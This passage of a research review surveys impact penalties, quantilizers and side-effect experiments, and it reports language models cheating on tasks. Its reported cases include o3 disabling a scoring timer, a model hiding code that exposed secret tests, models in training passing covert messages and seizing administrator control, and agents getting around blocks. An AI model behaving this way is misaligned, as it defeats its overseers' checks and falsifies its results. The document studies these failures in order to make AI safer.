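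With the same total limit, the 20-nat teacher also gave a larger share of empty replies in longer episodes, although its divergence per token was lower. Developers who watched only the divergence per token would have seen an improvement. A commenter on the forum post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested also applying the penalty to high-level summaries of the text, guessing that strange text with a low divergence would look strange in summary, but said this would need to be tested.

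The experiment shows a trained system using a small divergence to make a lasting change in its behaviour. A silent teacher is far from a catastrophe, though, and the experiment doesn't show that the highest-reward behaviour is always simple, which the theorem relies on.

### Doing only what the trusted policy surely might do

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of models of human behaviour that are plausible given the data, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three plausible models give a 5%, 1% and 0% chance that people would pay an odd invoice, the imitator assigns 0%, and an AI with any finite limit can't pay it.

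With high probability, the true policy is one of the plausible models. If it is, the pessimistic probabilities are never higher than the true ones, so an AI within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the people being imitated.

The probabilities no longer add up to 1, and the remainder is the probability that the AI asks a person for help. If the models disagree about everything, it always asks. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that requests for help become rare over time, but nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a real language model. A handful of separately trained models might approximate it. Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to rely on this approximation where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

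Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use the agent's uncertainty differently. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent believes that a reward of −L, a large loss, is also possible. After a long record of high rewards, the agent becomes wary of novel schemes. For example, suppose it reliably earns 0.9, and it estimates that a new scheme would probably earn 1 but has one chance in a thousand of earning −1,000. The agent values the scheme at about 0, so it carries on as before. This does not protect people from a harmful scheme if the agent becomes sure that the scheme carries no risk of the large loss.

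### Small changes in action, large changes in result

The penalties in language-model training compare actions, and small changes in each action can add up to a very different outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this with a simulated diabetes patient whose insulin an AI controls. The true reward is the patient's health, but the AI's reward also counts the cost of insulin. If the AI gives slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at each step, its actions diverge only slightly from the policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

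They therefore penalize differences in the *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. This partly returns to measuring the world, but compares it with the states a trusted policy usually reaches.

They also replaced KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which grows much faster when the AI does something the trusted policy rarely does. If the trusted policy reaches some state 0.01% of the time and the AI reaches it 1% of the time, the KL divergence is about 0.04 and the χ² divergence is about 0.98. The gap is much larger in the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, where the policy that aimed for errors above 1,000 had a KL divergence of only 0.15 but has a χ² divergence of about 100,000. The χ² penalty closes the loophole in that example, but a still heavier tail, such as 1 ÷ *x*^1.5, would reopen it.

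Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much the AI improves on the trusted policy. It depends on *r*, the correlation between the AI's reward and the true reward in the situations that the trusted policy usually reaches:

true improvement ≥ (improvement in the AI's reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

Both improvements are measured in standard deviations. If *r* is 0.8, χ² is 4 and the AI's reward improves by 2, the true improvement is at least (2 − 1.2) ÷ 0.8 = 1. If χ² is 25 instead, the bound is −1.25, so an improvement is no longer guaranteed. They also proved that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a bound of this kind.

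They tested the penalties in five settings, each with a flawed reward:

- In a traffic simulator, the reward was average speed, and the AI learned to block the slip roads so that cars on the motorway moved freely.
- In a simulated pandemic, the reward left out the political cost of lockdowns.
- In the diabetes simulator, it favoured cheaper treatment.
- In a small grid, a robot watering tomatoes could stand in a sprinkler from which all the plants appeared to be watered.
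- In language-model training, a small reward model stood in for a larger one.

The table shows each method's median true reward over five runs, using its best penalty weight. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes scores are in thousands.

| Setting | No penalty | Trusted policy | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
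| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.4 | 16.8 | 16.9 | not tested |

Without a penalty, the AI did far worse than the trusted policy in every setting. Penalizing actions that differed from the trusted policy's prevented most of the damage, but the AI barely improved on the trusted policy in the pandemic simulator and did slightly worse in the diabetes one. With the χ² penalty on states and actions, the diabetes AI came close to one trained on the true reward. For a language model that writes a single reply, comparing policies by actions alone is equivalent to comparing them by states and actions, so the small gain for language models comes only from using χ². Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two comparisons to differ once developers trained models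 on long conversations or on tasks with tools.

These results use the best penalty weight, which a designer who didn't know the true reward would have to choose some other way. The formula can be used to choose it, but only with an estimate of *r*. The occupancy penalty worked over a wider range of weights. But it relies on a trained network to estimate how unusual the AI's states are, so a strong optimizer might look for unusual states that the network rates as ordinary. Outside a simulator, somebody also has to decide which features make two states different, which is the same problem that air molecules and poisonous gases pose for impact measures.

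### Sampling from the best fraction

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how hard the AI optimizes. Her *quantilizer* ranks the actions that a trusted policy might take by their expected reward and picks one at random from the best fraction, *q*. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the best 10%. When *q* is 1, it imitates the trusted policy, and as *q* approaches 0, it comes closer to always picking the highest-ranked action.

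With *q* = 10%, the quantilizer chooses only from the best actions that together have a 10% probability under the trusted policy, and makes each of them ten times as likely. In general, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as under the trusted policy, so if harm is never negative, expected harm is at most 1/*q* times as high. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

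Suppose that when careful people design a plan, the probability that it is catastrophic is one in a million. A 0.1-quantilizer would then choose a catastrophic plan with a probability of at most one in 100,000, and a 0.01-quantilizer with a probability of at most one in 10,000. These bounds hold even if the catastrophic plans earn the highest rewards. The AI can't get around them by finding a cleverer plan, because they don't depend on a measure of impact that the plan could evade.

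A KL limit is much looser. A 0.01-quantilizer diverges from the trusted policy by at most 4.6 nats, but an AI that can choose any policy within that limit can raise the probability of the one-in-a-million catastrophe to about 38%.

The same bound limits some of the ways around an impact penalty. In MIRI's example, a quantilizer has to cure cancer. If lowering cancer deaths by increasing another fatal disease is very unlikely under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer is unlikely to do it. It is also unlikely to hand its task to an unrestrained maximizer if the trusted policy would hardly ever do so, which makes it harder to get around the penalty by building a subagent.

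### Where the quantilizer's bound stops protecting

The bound is only as good as the trusted distribution. If careful people cause a disaster one time in 200, a 0.01-quantilizer may do so half the time. If the trusted distribution is a learned imitation, it may give a small chance to an action that people never take, which is the problem Cohen and colleagues identified. If that chance is one in 22,000, a 0.01-quantilizer may take the action one time in 220.

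The bound also covers only one choice. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a theft takes five unusual steps, and a trusted person would take each one time in ten and all five one time in 100,000. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each step separately could take all five with certainty. If it chose among complete plans instead, the chance of the theft would be at most one in 10,000.

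Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, worked out what the bound implies for choosing *q*. Suppose a trusted policy's plans do an average of 2 units of harm that the reward doesn't count. The rewards below are invented for illustration.

| *q* | Average reward | Most uncounted harm (2 ÷ *q*) | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 2 | 48 |
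| 0.5 | 60 | 4 | 56 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 95 | 200 | −105 |

Here a moderate *q* guarantees a better result than imitation, and a small one guarantees almost nothing.

This calculation assumes that the reward can overstate a plan's value but not understate it. If ordinary plans also do good that the reward doesn't count, that good can cancel out the harm in the average. For example, if 1% of plans do 100 units of uncounted harm and another 1% do 100 units of uncounted good, the average is 0. A 0.01-quantilizer still does 100 units of harm if the harmful plans are the ones ranked highest. Carey proved that when uncounted effects have no limit in either direction, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

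He also tested quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations of three games. The rewards were flawed, and agents that maximized them exploited the flaws in all three games. One agent, rewarded for leaning forward instead of walking, fell over. The quantilizers did better than these maximizers in every game. But they clearly beat plain imitation in only one game, with *q* at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than it in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only one where the theory gave a guarantee. This may be partly because the learned quantilizers only approximated real ones.

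The limit on rare plans also applies to good ones. If careful researchers had a one-in-a-billion chance of proposing a particular cure for cancer, a 0.01-quantilizer would propose it with probability at most one in ten million, however highly the reward ranked it. Designers could lower *q* until the cure became likely, but the bound would then allow an equally high probability of any catastrophe that the researchers had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing.

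## Gridworlds, SafeLife and language models: what trained agents have done

If the argument against impact penalties is right, a penalty should restrain an agent that searches poorly but fail to restrain one that searches well. Researchers have tested impact penalties on simple agents in small worlds, and some of the penalties worked. Most of the evidence about stronger agents comes from language models that cheat on their tasks, and it concerns task scores rather than impact penalties.

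### Five small worlds

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) compares several versions of AUP in five gridworlds, each built around one side effect. The agent earns 1 for doing its task. If it causes the side effect, the researchers subtract 2 from its performance score, a deduction the agent never sees. Its auxiliary goals are thirty random rules that give every state a score between 0 and 1, so they contain no information about crates, people or vases.

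The full version of AUP uses the stepwise inaction baseline with rollouts and counts both gains and losses of ability. Four other versions each change one of these choices.

| Side effect | No penalty | Full AUP | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Losses only | No rollouts | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedging a crate in a corner | causes it | avoids it | avoids it | avoids it | avoids it | avoids it | avoids it |
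| Bumping into a person | causes it | avoids it | avoids it | avoids it | avoids it | avoids it | avoids it |
| Disabling the off switch | causes it | avoids it | causes it | avoids it | causes it | causes it | causes it |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | avoids it | avoids it | avoids it | causes it | avoids it | avoids it | causes it |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | avoids it | avoids it | causes it | avoids it | avoids it | avoids it | avoids it |

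Only the full version of AUP avoided all five. The relative reachability penalty tested here used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected that it would also avoid all five if it used AUP's stepwise baseline and also counted gains. The comparison is therefore better evidence for those two choices than for attainable utility itself.

The agents in these grids were capable in some ways. Except for those with no penalty or no rollouts, they planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. With five possible moves, there are about two million nine-step plans, and the planner always picked the best one. When a penalty formula had a gap, the planners exploited it. For example, the inaction baseline led them to put the vase back.

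The grids lack a rich domain, the second of Yudkowsky's preconditions. They contain no parts for building a second robot and nobody the agent could persuade, since the person in the second level only paces back and forth. A penalty can pass in such a world because so simple a world can offer no way around it, just as there is no way around a ban on the centre square in noughts and crosses.

### A larger world with one auxiliary goal

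Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife as a harder test. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), they wrote that impact measures needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. SafeLife follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, and simple patterns can grow into chaotic ones. An agent walks through the grid, creating and destroying cells. Cells next to the agent cannot come to life or die, so it can disrupt a moving pattern by coming close.

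Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained AUP agents in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. The agent took random actions for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress each observation into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. This replaced the random goals used in the gridworlds, which would have taken far too long to learn in a world with billions of states. The agent then spent a million steps learning to pursue the auxiliary reward, and 3.9 million steps learning its real task while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

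For comparison, the researchers trained one agent with no penalty and another with a penalty for distance from the starting state. They measured side effects by how far the green patterns in the grid, which don't affect the task reward, ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

| Task | AUP's reward, compared with no penalty | AUP's side effects, compared with no penalty | Penalty on distance from the start, compared with AUP |
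|---|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | higher | 28% | less reward, also few side effects |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% | less reward, far fewer side effects |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | lower | 63% | less reward, fewer side effects |
| Build grey patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% | usually no reward at all |

The penalty on distance from the start did well in the first three tasks because nothing in them changes by itself. In the fourth, which has its own random changes, its agent wandered erratically, and only AUP worked. In two tasks, AUP agents earned more reward than unpenalized ones. Turner and colleagues guessed that the penalty had also helped the agent learn.

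They then varied the settings in the first task. Side effects tended to increase with the number of different levels the agents trained on, but for every number of levels, even the worst AUP setting caused fewer side effects than having no penalty. With λ well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary goals gave poor results, and they could not explain why this differed from the gridworlds, where more goals had reduced side effects.

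This is good evidence that a general penalty can reduce side effects with little loss of task performance, in a world where nobody could list the side effects in advance. But it doesn't test the argument about strong optimizers, because the researchers varied λ, the goals and the number of levels, but not the agent's capability. In the example of three plans, a designer who tested only the weak searcher would also have seen harmless behaviour.

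Using a single auxiliary goal reduced the compute the method needed, but it might also make the penalty easier for a strong agent to get around. Armstrong's robot had only one attainable utility to hold steady while its subagent did the work. A strong agent in SafeLife would be in the same position if the environment contained anything it could use to build a subagent. Turner and colleagues warned developers not to rely blindly on a side-effect penalty, however well tested.

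### Making the agent more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the capability of agents, though with flawed rewards and no impact penalty. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated settings and trained agents of different sizes on each. The largest networks were between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest. They measured each agent by the true reward, which it had not been trained on.

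| Setting | Flawed rewards | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin for a diabetes patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One traffic task rewarded average speed, as did the traffic simulator in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars slightly, and only networks above a certain size learned to block the slip road. Pan and colleagues call such a jump a phase transition and point out that extrapolating from smaller agents would not have predicted it.

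The flawed rewards were plausible, and in most cases they rose and fell with the true reward, even for agents that exploited them. Goodhart's law would operate the same way on a measure of impact that is right about most plans.

Other kinds of capability had similar effects. More training in Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control over the cars in the traffic simulator left the flawed reward about the same and lowered the true reward.

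But in four of the nine cases, larger networks did no harm. In one version of Riverraid, the flawed reward was for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the real game, because the flawed reward was good enough. Greater capability makes things worse only if an agent can get more reward by exploiting a flaw than by doing the job, and an impact penalty fails under the same condition.

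They also tried to detect the bad agents by how far their actions departed from those of a trusted smaller agent. Each of the three detectors they reported did poorly on at least one task, where it rated a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the detectors compared actions, they had the same weakness as KL penalties on actions.

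### Language models that cheat on tests

The agents of 2022 were small networks that each controlled one simulator and could not understand what their designers wanted. One might hope that a system that does understand its designers' intent would not exploit a flawed score.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is evidence against that hope. METR, which measures what AI models can do, gave OpenAI's o3 programming and AI research tasks with automatic scoring. When asked to write fast code, o3 wrote a program that disabled the timer, found the correct answer the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. METR asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time.

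METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on another set, where the model could read the whole scoring program, and o3 eventually cheated in every run of one of those tasks. METR thought the visible scoring program might explain the difference, but the second set was also harder.

Telling the model not to cheat barely helped. METR ran one task twenty times with each of several instructions, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, reprints the results. The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original wording, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to "reward hack", and 95% when asked to use only the methods the designer probably intended. With twenty runs each, these differences are too small to mean much.

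A year later, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. The answer depended on how METR treated the cheating:

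- about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure
- about 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400
- more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

Studies have reached different results on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero lists two in which they generally did, although one found an exception for OpenAI's GPT models and the other for Anthropic's Claude models. A third study found that more capable models cheated less. Rogero also cites a finding that models that behave well on ordinary tasks may cheat on harder versions of them.

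A possible explanation is that a more capable model finds more ways to cheat but has less need to, because it fails at fewer tasks. If that is right, the rate of cheating would depend on how hard the task is for the model. An impact penalty might then increase cheating, since it makes tasks harder by ruling out some honest ways of doing them.

### When developers close one route

Yudkowsky's argument predicts that when designers block one bad plan, the AI will turn to a similar one. Rogero's review contains several reports of this.

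Developers of the Qwen models blocked commands that their coding agents had been using to look up answers on GitHub, a site that hosts software. The agents tried to get around the block with other commands. For over two months, models in training at OpenAI exploited an internal system for managing software, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. After the system crashed in July 2026, OpenAI took away their access and patched the weaknesses. Within days, the models found another way to send messages through the same system, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests.

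These cases fit the nearest unblocked strategy pattern well, including the reuse of the same system. But they are incidents that people noticed and wrote about, and people would rarely report a block that worked. Rogero also says researchers generally agree that tests that are harder to exploit reduce cheating.

Penalties can have a worse effect than blocks. A developer can use a second model to detect cheating and subtract reward when it finds any. METR warned that this would also reward cheating that the second model can't detect, and cited findings by OpenAI that training against an exploit sometimes led models to cheat in subtler ways. METR preferred to use the second model only to find the exploit, then repair the scoring program instead of punishing the model being trained. METR found it reassuring that Sol cheated openly enough for OpenAI and METR to catch it, but said that if a later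 model cheated much less, it would have to consider whether that model had learned to hide its cheating.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tries the patching approach deliberately. While a language model trains on a flawed reward model, the method adds penalties for specific bad habits and can bring back penalties it dropped earlier. In training for clinical counselling, from step 5 it penalized telling clients what they must have realized before they had said it, and from step 15 it penalized over-elaborate hypothetical questions. In creative writing, it penalized circular, pseudo-profound dialogue from step 10 and garbled fragments of text from step 15.

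On new prompts, the penalized habits were rarer than in a model trained on the reward model alone, but new penalties kept becoming necessary. This sequence resembles Yudkowsky's story of the happiness-maximizing AI, though the later habits may have developed independently of the earlier penalties.

All this evidence concerns scores on tasks. A test of a program's output has obvious gaps because it checks only a few outputs, while an impact measure is supposed to cover everything the AI changes, so an agent might find gaps in it much more rarely. But the agents' tendency to look for another method when one is blocked does carry over.

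### Side-effect penalties for language-model agents

A few experiments from 2026 penalize harmful side effects in language-model agents, but none trains a strong model against a general measure of impact.

The closest is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the variant of AUP that recalibrates λ as it runs. The agent proposes several actions, and weaker models score each one. The penalty adds up how far each weaker model's score for an action is from its score for a cautious default action. The system takes the action with the highest value after the penalty. It raises λ after a violation and lowers it after a safe step. With a target of one violation in ten, a violation raises λ by nine times as much as a safe step lowers it.

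In one test, a version of Claude played a text adventure game in which players can lie, steal and hurt people to get ahead, while five smaller models supervised.

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about 40% without a measurable loss of reward, while the strictest eliminated most of the agent's gains from playing freely. In a second test, the researchers secretly told a coding agent to hide a security flaw in about half of its most thorough solutions. Without the penalty, 55% of the solutions the system accepted had a flaw, and 29% of all solutions passed the software's tests. With a target of 5%, those rates fell to 5% and 14.3%. Always accepting the least thorough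 solution would have given no flaws and a pass rate of 12%.

The formal guarantee assumes that every action except the default has a penalty above zero. If the weaker models score a harmful action almost the same as the default, λ has to become very large before the system rejects it. The system would never reject an action they score exactly the same, and Armstrong's timed subagent has the same measured impact as the default. The coding agent was told to write flaws that looked like ordinary choices, but it wasn't trained against its overseers, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have learned to fool them. The guarantee also concerns the rate of violations over a long run, which the paper acknowledges is a poor fit for very rare catastrophes. A system can meet a 5% target with one violation in a thousand steps, even if that violation is a disaster.

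Two other experiments penalize harms that the designers define in advance. *RLVP* (2026) trained a small language model to do tasks on a computer, with a reward for the outcome and a separate penalty for harmful actions along the way. The penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold, and the model took about three times as many productive actions, so it did not become passive. But models this small almost never complete these tasks, with or without the penalty, so the experiment can't show how much the penalty would reduce a competent agent's ability to complete them.

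In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do each other favours that sometimes damaged the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% among favours set up as traps. The agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, so part of the safety gain came from helping less.

### Reward as a cause and not a goal

The arguments about impact penalties usually treat the AI as a system that tries to get the highest possible score, penalty included. Turner later warned that reward shapes a trained system without necessarily becoming its goal, and this warning applies to those arguments. In reinforcement learning, a training program runs the agent, calculates a reward and adjusts the agent's network to make behavior that earned more reward more likely. The agent itself need not represent the reward or try to get it.

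A SafeLife agent trained with AUP has learned to steer around green patterns. This doesn't show that the agent compares attainable utilities or would look for a plan that lowers its penalty. The penalty is calculated only during training.

This weakens the argument's first precondition, that the AI searches for consequences, in the form that critics of impact penalties use. If low measured impact isn't among the agent's goals, it has no reason to look for plans whose impact the formula underrates. Training can still reinforce such a plan, but only if the agent happens to try it. But the penalty also no longer guarantees cautious behavior. In a new situation, an agent that learned caution in training might stay cautious, or it might turn out to want something that the penalty never affected.

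Evidence from language models is mixed on whether trained systems come to care about their score. METR noted that its tests gave o3 no reward for a high score, so the model must have learned to cheat in training and carried the habit over. One would expect this if reward shapes behaviour without becoming a goal. Rogero also describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained o3 to hold certain beliefs about what users, developers and the grading program preferred. When these preferences conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader's, and this tendency grew as its reinforcement learning progressed. So a trained system may come to care about its score, or something close to it, even though nothing in the method requires this.

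The precondition requires the AI to pursue some result and to try another route when one is closed, but that result doesn't have to be reward. The agents that got around the blocks at Qwen and OpenAI did this, whatever their final goals were. Some designs do select actions by their penalized score, including the gridworld planners and the system that picks among an agent's proposals, so Turner's caveat doesn't help there. Those systems are limited by how few plans they compare, at most about two million in the grids and a handful of proposals for the language models.
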